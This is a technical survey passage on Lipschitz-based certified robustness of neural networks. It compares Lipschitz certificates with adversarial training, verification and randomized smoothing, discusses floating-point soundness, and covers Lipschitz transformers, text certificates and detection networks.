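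Leino calls a certification method complete for a class of networks if, for every decision boundary the class can produce, at least one network with that boundary has certificates for exactly the robust inputs. Leino proved that Lipschitz certification is incomplete for piecewise-linear networks, so for some boundaries no choice of piecewise-linear network gives certificates for all the robust inputs. Lipschitz certification is complete for the class of all Lipschitz functions, so the limitation comes from piecewise linearity and not from using a single Lipschitz constant.

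Certificates can be much too small where many flat pieces of the decision boundary meet. Leino considers a corner formed by d perpendicular half-spaces, with level curves parallel to its sides, and a cube of width ε opposite the corner. No input in the cube receives a certificate at ε, but only inputs within ε of the corner lack robustness at that radius. Those inputs fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. The farthest input in the cube is √d · ε from the boundary, so the certificate can be √d times too small. The percentages are shares of volume, however, and real images may rarely fall in such regions.

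#### How much capacity a corner needs

A piecewise-linear network can approximate the arc with many short pieces. Leino tested this on synthetic points in the plane, at distance ε from a boundary with one right-angled corner. Two hidden units can represent this boundary, max(x₁, x₂) = 0, but trained networks with 20 hidden units left some points uncertified. A network with 200 certified nearly all of them. Leino concludes that tight certificates may need far more capacity than a robust boundary does, but cautions against extrapolating from this toy example.

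The factor of 100 probably overstates the difficulty. Many of the points lie exactly ε from the boundary, so a certificate that covers 98% of the distance counts as a failure. A deeper network can reach 98% with very few units. It replaces max(x₁, x₂) with the largest of five inner products between the input and unit vectors at 0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90°. The boundary stays the same, and every point in the positive quadrant is within 11.25° of one of the vectors, so the score is at least cos(11.25°), or 98%, of the true distance. The network computes this function by folding the plane three times, using three MaxMin layers with two units each and orthogonal weights.

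The same construction rounds corners in higher dimensions when it is applied to pairs of coordinates, then to pairs of the results, and so on. For 1,024 half-spaces, it takes 30 layers and certifies at least 82% of the distance, while the plain maximum certifies only 3% in the worst case. Piecewise-linear networks can therefore give good certificates, though not perfect ones, provided that training finds such functions.

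Leino points out that the loss rewards rounding only at corners close to training images. Training may therefore leave other corners unrounded. A test image near one of these may be robust but uncertified, so certified accuracy can generalize worse than clean accuracy.

In Leino's experiment, networks with too little capacity also tended to flatten the corner itself. This narrows the gap between certificates and attacks but makes the classifier fit the data less well. Certification may therefore lower clean accuracy even when the gap is small, as it is for SortNet.

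Leino proposes smooth activations that preserve the gradient's norm. LipNeXt's activation is still piecewise linear, but the network ends by taking the ℓ2 norm of each channel over all pixels. This norm has curved level sets, so strictly speaking, Leino's theorem doesn't apply to the network. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether this layer tightens the certificates.

### What local bounds recover

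A local Lipschitz bound, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, can reduce the second source of looseness, L/L_x. Methods that compute such bounds usually also combine the layers more tightly than a product of norms does. The certified radius is the smaller of R and M/(√2 · L_R), where L_R is the bound for inputs within a distance R of x. For example, with M = 0.5, R = 0.5 and L_R = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.393. With the same M but R = 0.4 and L_R = 0.6, M/(√2 · L_R) is 0.589, but the bound holds only within 0.4 of x, so the certified radius is 0.4.

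*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) describes a method for computing local Lipschitz bounds. On a robustly trained network, the mean certified radius was 6.14 times as large with these bounds as with the trivial global bound, the product of the layer norms. Locality probably doesn't account for the whole gain, since any tighter bound would also have increased the radius, and locality helped little in the 2018 measurements.

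Local bounds require a separate calculation for every input and every R tried. If all of a network's layers preserve the gradient, this calculation doesn't improve the bound, because the slope near every input already equals the global constant. Leino notes that earlier work on GloRo showed that global bounds are as powerful as local ones on any finite set of points, if training can choose the function.

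### Adversarial training and formal verification

The main alternatives to Lipschitz networks differ in what they guarantee and in when the work takes place.

| Method | Guarantee | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | one pass through the network |
| Formal verification | proof for the given input and radius | a solver run, which grows with the number of units |
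| Randomized smoothing | holds with a stated probability | thousands to tens of thousands of passes |
| Lipschitz network | proof | one pass |

Brau and colleagues explain that adversarial training gives no guarantee because the attack on each training image only approximates the worst perturbation. Training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and only tests against known attacks can measure the network's robustness.

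Adversarial training does better than Lipschitz constraints when robustness is measured by accuracy under attack. Chiron and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 86.99% on clean images and 61.88% under attack. The Lipschitz network with L = 32 had almost the same clean accuracy but only 41.93% under attack. The most robust Lipschitz network, LiST with an offset of 3, reached 53.04% under attack, with a clean accuracy about 10 points lower. An ordinary network fell from 92.95% to 0.28%. A stronger attack could lower any of these figures, but the Lipschitz networks, unlike the adversarially trained one, have a proven minimum accuracy at each radius.

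Formal verification runs a constraint solver on a trained network. A complete verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, but this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Incomplete verifiers solve an easier relaxation of the problem and sometimes return "unknown".

Verification tests a given radius, but a binary search can find the largest provable one. Each test halves the range, so ten tests narrow a range from 0 to 1 down to about 0.001. Even an exact verifier doesn't make a network more robust, and for an ordinarily trained network it would mostly prove that the radius is tiny. Verification can also be slow; COLT took 28 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set.

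### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over copies of it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. The base classifier that labels each copy can have any Lipschitz constant or not be Lipschitz at all.

The smoothed classifier nevertheless obeys a Lipschitz bound. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns a certain class for x plus noise. Let Ψ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Ψ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Ψ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Ψ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. Then

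Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in ℓ2.

Brau and colleagues cite this result from Salman, Li and colleagues (2019). One can derive it by following p as x moves in some direction:

- Let z be the noise component in that direction, divided by σ. Differentiating the Gaussian density shows that the slope of p is 1/σ times the average of z · f, where f is 1 if the base classifier returns the class and 0 otherwise.
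- The average of f is fixed at p. The average of z · f is therefore largest if f is 1 exactly where z is largest, which means z > −t with t = Ψ⁻¹(p).
- In that case the average of z · f equals φ(t), the height of the normal bell curve at t. The slope of p is thus at most φ(t)/σ.
- The slope of Ψ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(t). By the chain rule, the slope of Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1/σ.

Each class's transformed score is 1/σ-Lipschitz on its own, so the factor in the certificate is 2 instead of √2. With p_A and p_B for the probabilities of the two leading classes, this gives

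certified radius = (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

the radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is 0.64. A radius of 1 requires p_A = 0.977 with σ = 0.5, but only 0.841 with σ = 1. More noise thus makes a given vote worth more, but also makes the images harder to recognize.

The bound is exact if the base classifier's decision boundary is a single hyperplane, since σ · Ψ⁻¹(p) is then the signed distance to it. In general it is loose, because it has to hold for every possible base classifier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 was lower than its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Assuming that the base classifier is itself Lipschitz narrowed this gap, but the adjusted figures are approximations meant to explain it, not guarantees.

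Leino observes that smoothing also rounds the corners of a piecewise-linear network, and suggests that this may be one reason for its success.

#### Votes, failure probability and ImageNet

No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so smoothing estimates it from n noisy copies. Even if all n votes agree, p could be slightly below 1. If p were less than α^(1/n), a unanimous vote would have a probability below α, so the certificate can assume p ≥ α^(1/n) with a failure probability of at most α. For α = 0.1% and σ = 0.5, this limits the radius as follows:

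| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |

Hu and colleagues report that smoothing typically keeps the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but argue that even this is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it takes many more votes. When votes are unanimous, however, the number needed for the same bound grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so going from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles it. The compute that smoothing already needs is the larger obstacle. At 10,000 votes, smoothing takes less compute than a Lipschitz network only if one pass through the base classifier takes less than a ten-thousandth as much as one pass through the Lipschitz network.

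In 2023, Leino wrote that smoothing clearly outperformed deterministic methods in certified accuracy. The LipNeXt results don't make clear whether this still holds on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues chose an ℓ2 radius of 1 because smoothing papers commonly use it, but their table compares LipNeXt's 22.4% certified accuracy only with that of another Lipschitz network.

A fair comparison would need the same test images and matching training data. According to Hu and colleagues, most smoothing evaluations use at most 1,000 images because of the computation required. At that sample size, an accuracy of 22.4% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. LipNeXt's ImageNet models used no generated images in training, while smoothing can use a base classifier trained on any data. Some versions of smoothing also add a diffusion model that removes the noise before classification.

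## Whether a computed certificate can be wrong

The certified radius, margin / (√2 · L), is correct if the margin is exact and L is at least the network's true Lipschitz constant. This is a theorem about real numbers, but a program computes both quantities with rounded numbers and with algorithms that stop after finitely many steps. If it underestimates L or overestimates the margin, the radius it reports may extend past the decision boundary.

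### Norms that come out too small

Power iteration approaches a matrix's spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates the norm. If the estimate is 2% too low in each of 20 layers, the product of the estimates is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, times the product of the true norms. The program divides the margin by √2 times this product, so the certified radius comes out about 50% too large. For a margin of 0.5 and a true product of 1, it computes a radius of 0.53 instead of 0.354 and wrongly certifies the input at 108/255 (0.424). Dividing each layer's weights by the estimated norm doesn't fix the error, because each layer then has a norm of about 1.02 instead of 1.

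An inflated radius can still be valid, because the decision boundary may be much farther away than the correct certificate guarantees. The tighter a network's certificates are, the smaller the error needed to make one false.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, note that power iteration may also fail to converge. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has norm 2, but starting from the vector (0, 1), every step gives an estimate of 1. A random start makes this very unlikely, but the result is still an estimate.

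Stopping Björck orthonormalization early is safer, because it makes the certificates smaller but not false. In exact arithmetic, a single step corrects the scaling even if power iteration estimated the norm at only half its true value.

A truncated exponential series can err in either direction. With the 5 terms that SOC layers use in training, the error is at most 1/120 per layer, so the proven Lipschitz bound for 20 layers is 1.18. A program that certified with 5 terms but assumed a bound of 1 could report radii up to 18% too large. With the 12 terms used after training, the bound for 20 layers exceeds 1 by about 0.00000004.

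### Code that departs from the proof

A layer can also lose its bound when the code differs slightly from what the proof assumes. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves the length of every signal on a ring of three pixels. But if the code fills the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around, the kernel turns the signal (0, 1, 1) into (2/3, 4/3, 1/3), which is 8% longer. This matters for Fourier-based layers, whose kernels can cover the whole image. The safe way to use zeros is to pad the image with them, apply the layer to the larger ring and crop the result, because neither padding nor cropping lengthens the signal.

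Boissin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in SOC, whose proofs assume wrapping although its code pads with zeros. They consider the effect on the Lipschitz constant hard to determine. For the original layer, however, the change is harmless. The weights that connect two pixels depend only on their relative position, and zero padding only removes connections to positions outside the image, so the large matrix stays skew-symmetric and its exponential stays orthogonal.

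Changing the stride, the number of pixels by which the kernel moves, can cause a larger error. If a k × k kernel moves k pixels at a time, its patches don't overlap, and orthonormal rows are enough to make the layer 1-Lipschitz. At a stride of one pixel, the same layer can stretch an image by a factor of up to k.

The clearest error that Boissin and colleagues found was in the original implementation of the Householder activation, which lacked a factor of 1/√2 and was therefore √2-Lipschitz, although the published formula is 1-Lipschitz. With one such activation in each of 20 layers, the proven bound would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, instead of 1. Boissin and colleagues don't report whether the error affected any published certified accuracies.

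They found it with automatic tests that compute the singular values of each layer's Jacobian. The tests build the full matrix on 8 × 8 images for convolutions and use randomly sampled inputs for activations. Such tests easily catch a missing factor, but they don't prove a bound. They let singular values differ from 1 by a set tolerance, which ranges from 0.0001 to 0.005 depending on the method. Twenty layers with norms of 1.005 would pass at the loosest tolerance but inflate the radius by 10%.

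### Flaws in the GloRo code

Tobler and colleagues examined the reference code for GloRo, which estimates the layer norms by power iteration. They found three ways to make it certify inputs that are not robust:

- For layers with small weights, a constant that prevents division by zero distorted the power iteration, so the code underestimated the norm.
- If all the scores were equal, the code certified the input at every radius, although the margin was zero.
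- For extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero.

Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the first flaw on an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy and no robust training. They rescaled its layers in a way that hardly changed the true Lipschitz constants. The GloRo code then counted 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and certified at ε = 1.58. They found adversarial examples within this radius for 8,682 of the images that the code had certified, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

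Anyone who downloads a network and certifies it with faulty code could be misled in this way, because the supplier chose its weights. For networks trained normally with the GloRo method, the flaws seem to matter little. Tobler and colleagues certified only 0.02 percentage points fewer images than the GloRo code on MNIST and 0.30 points fewer on CIFAR-10. They consider the code adequate for training but recommend a verified program for certification.

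They wrote such a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original can change the predicted class. The proof applies to the code itself, so it rules out all three flaws. It assumes a few standard facts about vectors and matrices, and covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

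### Bounds from above

The verified program uses Gram iteration instead of power iteration, and so approaches the spectral norm from above. Gram iteration replaces W by WᵀW several times, computes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and takes as many square roots as there were replacements. This gives an upper bound because a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its Frobenius norm, and each square root undoes one replacement, which squares the spectral norm.

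The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has a true norm of 6.7082 and a Frobenius norm of 7.071. One round of Gram iteration gives 6.729, and two rounds give 6.7083. All three estimates are above the true norm, so stopping early makes the certificate smaller but not false.

To keep the numbers manageable, Tobler and colleagues rescale the matrix in each round and cut its entries off after 16 decimal places. They then add a bound on the resulting error to the norm. They use exact fractions for all the arithmetic, which is slow. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for their MNIST network and 19 hours for their CIFAR-10 network. The bounds are computed only once per network, and certifying each output afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds.

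Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reduced the computation for the same CIFAR-10 network to 19.5 seconds. The method computes the matrix products in float64 (64-bit floating point) and adds a proven bound on their rounding error. The norms agree with those computed using exact fractions to about ten digits.

Another remedy for networks with orthogonal weights is a final orthonormalization in float64, which takes little compute. If a singular value falls short of 1 by 0.0001, two more Björck steps reduce the shortfall to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. This changes the weights slightly, so the program has to recompute the scores.

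### Rounding inside the network

Even the verified program assumes that the network computes its scores exactly. Networks usually run in float32, which has about seven significant decimal digits, or in lower-precision formats. Rounding can make the outputs for two almost identical inputs differ by a whole rounding step, so the network as run does not strictly satisfy the theorem's Lipschitz bound.

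Murray looked for false certificates from the exact-arithmetic method that Tobler and colleagues had verified. The search found some for their three float32 networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. It found none among the certified test images at the usual radii.

Maliciously chosen weights made some certificates wrong. Murray added large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in float32. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the exact-arithmetic method still certified 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same was true of 204 certified images for Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and 370 for CIFAR-10.

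The remedy is to require a larger margin. With L for the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores, Murray certifies an input only if

computed margin > L · ε + E₀ + E_ε.

E₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the input itself, and E_ε bounds it at every other input within ε. Both are needed because the program uses the rounded margin at the input to guarantee the rounded margin at the others. The bounds grow from layer to layer and assume worst-case rounding at each step. Before deployment, one can tighten them by also running the network in float64 and measuring the difference between the two runs.

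The table shows the effect on certified accuracy. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, here with 62 classes. The network trained on it has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network.

| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Valid for float32 | Valid for float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
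| EMNIST | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the task, not the network's design. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, which is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST. In float16, a format with about three significant digits, Murray's method certified nothing on any dataset.

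Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that implements it is ordinary Python. Tobler and colleagues verified their program but not the network's arithmetic. So neither provides a verified program whose guarantee also covers rounding in the network.

### What LipNeXt's certificates would need

Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Storing a number in this format can change it by about 0.4%. Their paper doesn't state the precision of the final weights or of the scores used for certification, both of which can affect whether a certificate is correct.

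Each of LipNeXt's 32 blocks multiplies by three orthogonal matrices, R, Rᵀ and M, for 96 in all. If rounding raised each matrix's norm by 0.1%, the product of the norms would be 1.10 and the certified radii would be 10% too large. The projection at the end of each epoch makes the matrices orthogonal again, but storing the result in bfloat16 would undo part of this correction.

Rounding a d × d orthogonal matrix changes its norm by at most √d times the largest relative error of one entry. For 2,048 channels, this limit is 0.18 in bfloat16, which is too large to give a useful bound for 96 matrices. In float32 it is 0.0000027, and all 96 matrices together add less than 0.03% to the bound. The simplest remedy is to orthonormalize the final weights in float64, store them in float32 and reduce the radii by 0.03%.

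If the weights have to stay in bfloat16, the certifier can use Gram iteration to bound the norms of the stored matrices. This converges most slowly when all singular values are equal, as they nearly are here. After 12 rounds, each bound would still be about 0.09% too high, which would make the radii about 9% smaller than necessary. Each further round halves the excess in the bounds.

The scores need similar care. A certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. In bfloat16, scores between 8 and 16 are rounded to multiples of 0.0625, which can change the difference between two such scores by up to 0.0625, almost a third of the required margin. Earlier rounding errors add to this.

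Even float32 may not be precise enough for a proof. Murray's theory doesn't cover LipNeXt directly, but the main term of its bound gives a rough estimate of the worst-case rounding error. For 96 matrices with 2,048 channels and CIFAR-10 images of length 29, that estimate is about 15 in float32 and 0.00000003 in float64. Actual errors would be far smaller, so this isn't evidence that LipNeXt's published accuracies are substantially wrong.

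Running the network in float64 would make the error negligible, but the certificate would then apply only to that version, and a network deployed in bfloat16 would still need its own bound. Murray's program rejects any layer in which the number of inputs times the relative rounding error is 1 or more. This rules out a bfloat16 layer with 2,048 inputs, for which the product is 8. Graphics processors commonly add up 16-bit products in 32 bits, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves a proof for such hardware to future work.

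## Attention, text and other uses beyond image classification

Fully connected and convolutional networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, even when its value is unknown. Brau and colleagues name attention as the exception among standard layers. Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and represents each token by a vector called an embedding. Attention then replaces each vector with a weighted average of all of them. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm.

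### Why attention can be arbitrarily steep

The problem appears even when each token is a single number. To compute the new value of token i, standard attention gives token j a weight proportional to exp(a · xᵢxⱼ), where a is determined by the trained parameters. The N attention weights for token i sum to 1.

If xᵢ is 0, all the weights are equal, so the new value is the mean of the tokens. A small increase in xᵢ moves weight towards the larger tokens if a is positive. Differentiating the new value with respect to xᵢ at this point gives

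slope = a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N.

The variance can be arbitrarily large, so the slope is unbounded. For example, with tokens 0, 100 and −100 and a = 1, the new value of the first token is 0. Moving that token from 0 to 0.1 puts almost all the weight on the token 100, and the new value jumps to nearly 100. Kim and colleagues show that adding biases doesn't solve the problem.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the size of the inputs is limited, but the constant depends on the limit. For the tokens 0, s and −s, the slope is 2s²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 for s = 1 and 67 for s = 10. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the bounds for real attention layers grow with both sequence length and input size.

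Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which needs no such limit. It computes attention weights from distances instead of inner products, so in one dimension the weights are proportional to exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²). A distant token still adds to the variance, but its weight shrinks much faster than its squared distance grows. For the tokens 0, s and −s, the slope at 0 is at most about 1.65 for any s.

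L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only if it transforms both tokens with the same matrix before comparing them. Each token then has distance 0 from itself, so at least one weight is large before normalization. With two different matrices, as in standard attention, a token could be far from every token, including itself, and normalization would scale the tiny weights up to a substantial size.

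The proven bound is still large. In the ℓ2 norm, it grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length. For 1,024 tokens and one attention head (a single attention operation) with 64 dimensions and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 75.

### A 1-Lipschitz attention layer

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, made attention 1-Lipschitz by subtracting the average. Their layer computes

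x − η · (weighted average of Ay over all tokens y),

with weights proportional to exp(x · Ay), where A is a trained matrix and η a step size. In one dimension, the slope with respect to x is 1 − η · (weighted variance of Ay). The variance that made ordinary attention steep now has a minus sign in front of it. If no Ay is longer than B, the variance is at most B², and any η up to 2/B² keeps the slope between −1 and 1. The argument is the same as for the convex potential layer, although this layer needs bounded inputs.

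The bound of 1 holds when the token x changes and its context, the other tokens, stays fixed. The output also has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the context, but that constant depends on the range of the inputs and the number of layers. A certificate against an attacker who can alter every token would need both constants.

Furuya and colleagues proved that, on bounded inputs, transformers built from these layers can approximate arbitrarily well any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C. The theorem treats the context as a probability distribution, so it holds for any number of tokens. Like the earlier theorem on residual ReLU networks, it sets no norm limit on the first linear map and covers only transformers that happen to satisfy the Lipschitz limits as a whole.

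### Training transformers under a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how well a constrained transformer can predict text. They changed three parts of the usual design:

- In a network with N layers, a residual connection computes ((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x) instead of x + block(x), whose bound can double at every layer.
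- Attention divides the inner products by the dimension d instead of √d, which makes it 1-Lipschitz as long as its inputs have norm 1.
- The network has no layer normalization. This operation rescales every vector to a standard size, so it can greatly magnify changes to a very short vector.

They measure vectors by the root mean square (RMS) of their entries and use the largest RMS norm of any token.

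After every training step, the method also limits the norm of each weight matrix. The choice of optimizer matters here. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, makes all the singular values of an update roughly equal, so the update's spectral norm is at most the step size η. Suppose weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, multiplies a matrix of norm w by 1 − λη before the update. The new norm is at most

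w(1 − λη) + η,

which can't exceed 1/λ if w didn't. With λ = 0.1, the norm stays at or below 10 throughout training. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, doesn't control the norm of its updates, so weight decay gives no such guarantee.

Newhouse and colleagues also designed spectral soft cap, a constraint for Muon. It replaces each singular value s with t = s − αs³ and then t with t + αt³. For α = 0.1, this reduces a singular value of 1 by 2.7% but a value of 0.1 by only 0.0003%. Spectral normalization would shrink both by the same proportion. Across 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon achieved lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

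A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On internet text, the constraint hurt performance much more. The table gives results for transformers with 145 million parameters, where accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

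| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained, soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| Same design, no constraint | none | none | 0.7 billion | training diverged | – |

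Matching the standard model took four times as many training tokens and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, even a margin of 100 certifies a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶². The smallest positive number that float32 can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certified ball contains no other float32 input. The bound is almost certainly far above the true Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues calculate it from worst-case activation sizes, and the activations they measured on 393,000 tokens were small. But small activations don't prove that the constant is small, because it depends on how fast values change, not how large they are.

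Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks, because an RMS norm averages over all entries and a model of this kind scores about 50,000 possible next tokens. If the whole permitted change falls on two scores, a change of RMS size ε in the embeddings can shrink the margin between them by √2 · √50,000 · 10ε, or about 3,200ε. The embeddings have RMS norms of at most 1, so replacing one token is usually a far larger change than such a certificate could cover.

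The constraint did help with training. Large transformers usually need layer normalization and similar measures to keep their activations from growing out of control. The constrained models trained without these measures, while the same design without weight limits diverged. The largest activation fell from 148,480, which is too large for float16, to 160. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that such small values could make it easier to train and run models at low precision, but they haven't tested this and don't know whether training would stay stable in larger models.

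### Certificates for text

A certificate for a language model could cover an ℓ2 ball around a text's embeddings, but such a ball doesn't match the ways a text can be reworded. Only a finite set of vectors corresponds to tokens, so if the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the ball contains no text except the original. A ball wide enough to include one useful synonym also includes every other token at that distance, whatever it means. The ball also can't account for inserted words, because "the film was really good" has one more vector than "the film was good", and the ℓ2 distance between sequences of different lengths is undefined.

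Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead measure changes to a text by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Their method, LipsLev, computes a Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance for convolutional ReLU classifiers that read text character by character.

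The layers inside the network produce sequences of vectors, so the method needs an edit distance for vectors too. In the ERP distance, inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them, and the cheapest series of edits counts. Each part of the network then has its own constant:

- For the embedding layer, it is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
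- For a convolution that covers q neighbouring characters, it is the sum of the norms of its q weight matrices, because each character affects q positions of the output.
- For the score difference between classes y and j, it is the norm of w_y − w_j, the difference between the classes' rows in the last layer.

Their product G limits how much one edit can change the score difference, so

certified radius = (score difference) / G, rounded down,

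with the smallest result over all rival classes. If the score difference is 1.9 and G is 0.8, the quotient is 2.375, and no two edits can change the prediction. If the quotient is exactly 2, however, two edits could produce a tie, so the safe radius is 1. The published formula overlooks this case.

The alternative is to check every possible edit. A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 has about 28,000 variants at distance 1 and several hundred million at distance 2, while LipsLev needs a single pass through the network. Interval bounds can't handle insertions or deletions because they assume an input of fixed length. Randomized smoothing can handle them, but its guarantees are probabilistic.

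On AG-News, a collection of short news articles, LipsLev certified 38.80% of the texts at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. The dataset has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would have a certified accuracy of 25% at every distance. The result at distance 1 is therefore modest, and the result at distance 2 is of little use because it falls below this baseline.

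A radius of 1 or 2 covers typing errors, since swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits. It doesn't cover paraphrases, which can take dozens of edits. At larger radii, edit distance would stop matching meaning, because inserting "not" and a space takes only four edits and can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Labelling every pixel

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* certifies networks that label each pixel of an image, for example as "road" or "pedestrian". It computes a certified radius for each pixel with the usual formula, then accounts for the fact that one perturbation has to attack all the pixels at once. A perturbation of size ε can move the scores of all pixels together by at most Lε in ℓ2, so the squared radii of the pixels that change class sum to at most ε².

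For example, let ε be 0.1 and let four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.2. The first three are individually vulnerable, but their squared radii sum to 0.011, which exceeds the limit of ε² = 0.01, so at most two pixels can change. In general, one sorts the pixels by radius, smallest first, and counts how many can be included before the sum of their squared radii exceeds the limit. This takes almost no time.

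The network is a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3. Its design is convolutional because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it was compared with SegCertify, which applies randomized smoothing to an unconstrained network. Certified accuracy here is the guaranteed share of correctly labelled pixels.

| ℓ2 radius | Method | Passes per image | Time per image | Certified accuracy |
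|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 81.80% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 62 seconds | 83.13% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 77.34% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63 seconds | 84.84% |

Smoothing with 120 passes leads by 7.5 points at a radius of 0.17 and by at least 3 points at 0.1, since a certificate at 0.17 also holds at 0.1. The smoothing figures come from only 100 images, and part of the lead comes from a better base network. When both methods certified the same Lipschitz network on photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to beat the Lipschitz bound.

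These radii are tiny for such large images. The Cityscapes images have 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and three colour channels, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 allows every channel value to change by only about a seventieth of a brightness step. In a test where the network marked polyps in endoscopy images, the certificate at ε = 0.1 guaranteed only that an attack could hide at most 61% of a polyp's pixels on average. At ε = 0.3, the figure was 87%.

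### Object detection without a certificate

An object detector has to draw a box around each object as well as name it. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the convolutional detector SSD with orthonormalized convolutions and GroupSort. They left out transformer-based detectors because those use attention. They kept one max-pooling layer, which has a Lipschitz constant of 3 because each input value appears in nine overlapping windows and can affect all nine outputs.

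LipSSD has no certificates because the part that predicts the boxes has no Lipschitz constraint, and the later step that discards overlapping boxes is hard to bound. The evidence for its robustness therefore comes from attacks. The table gives mean average precision in percent, which counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one enough. The scaled version multiplies each convolution's output by a factor that raises the Lipschitz constant.

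| Dataset and ℓ2 attack size | Detector | Clean | Attack on class scores | Attack that hides objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | LipSSD, scaled | 65.1 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD, scaled | 80.0 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
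| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
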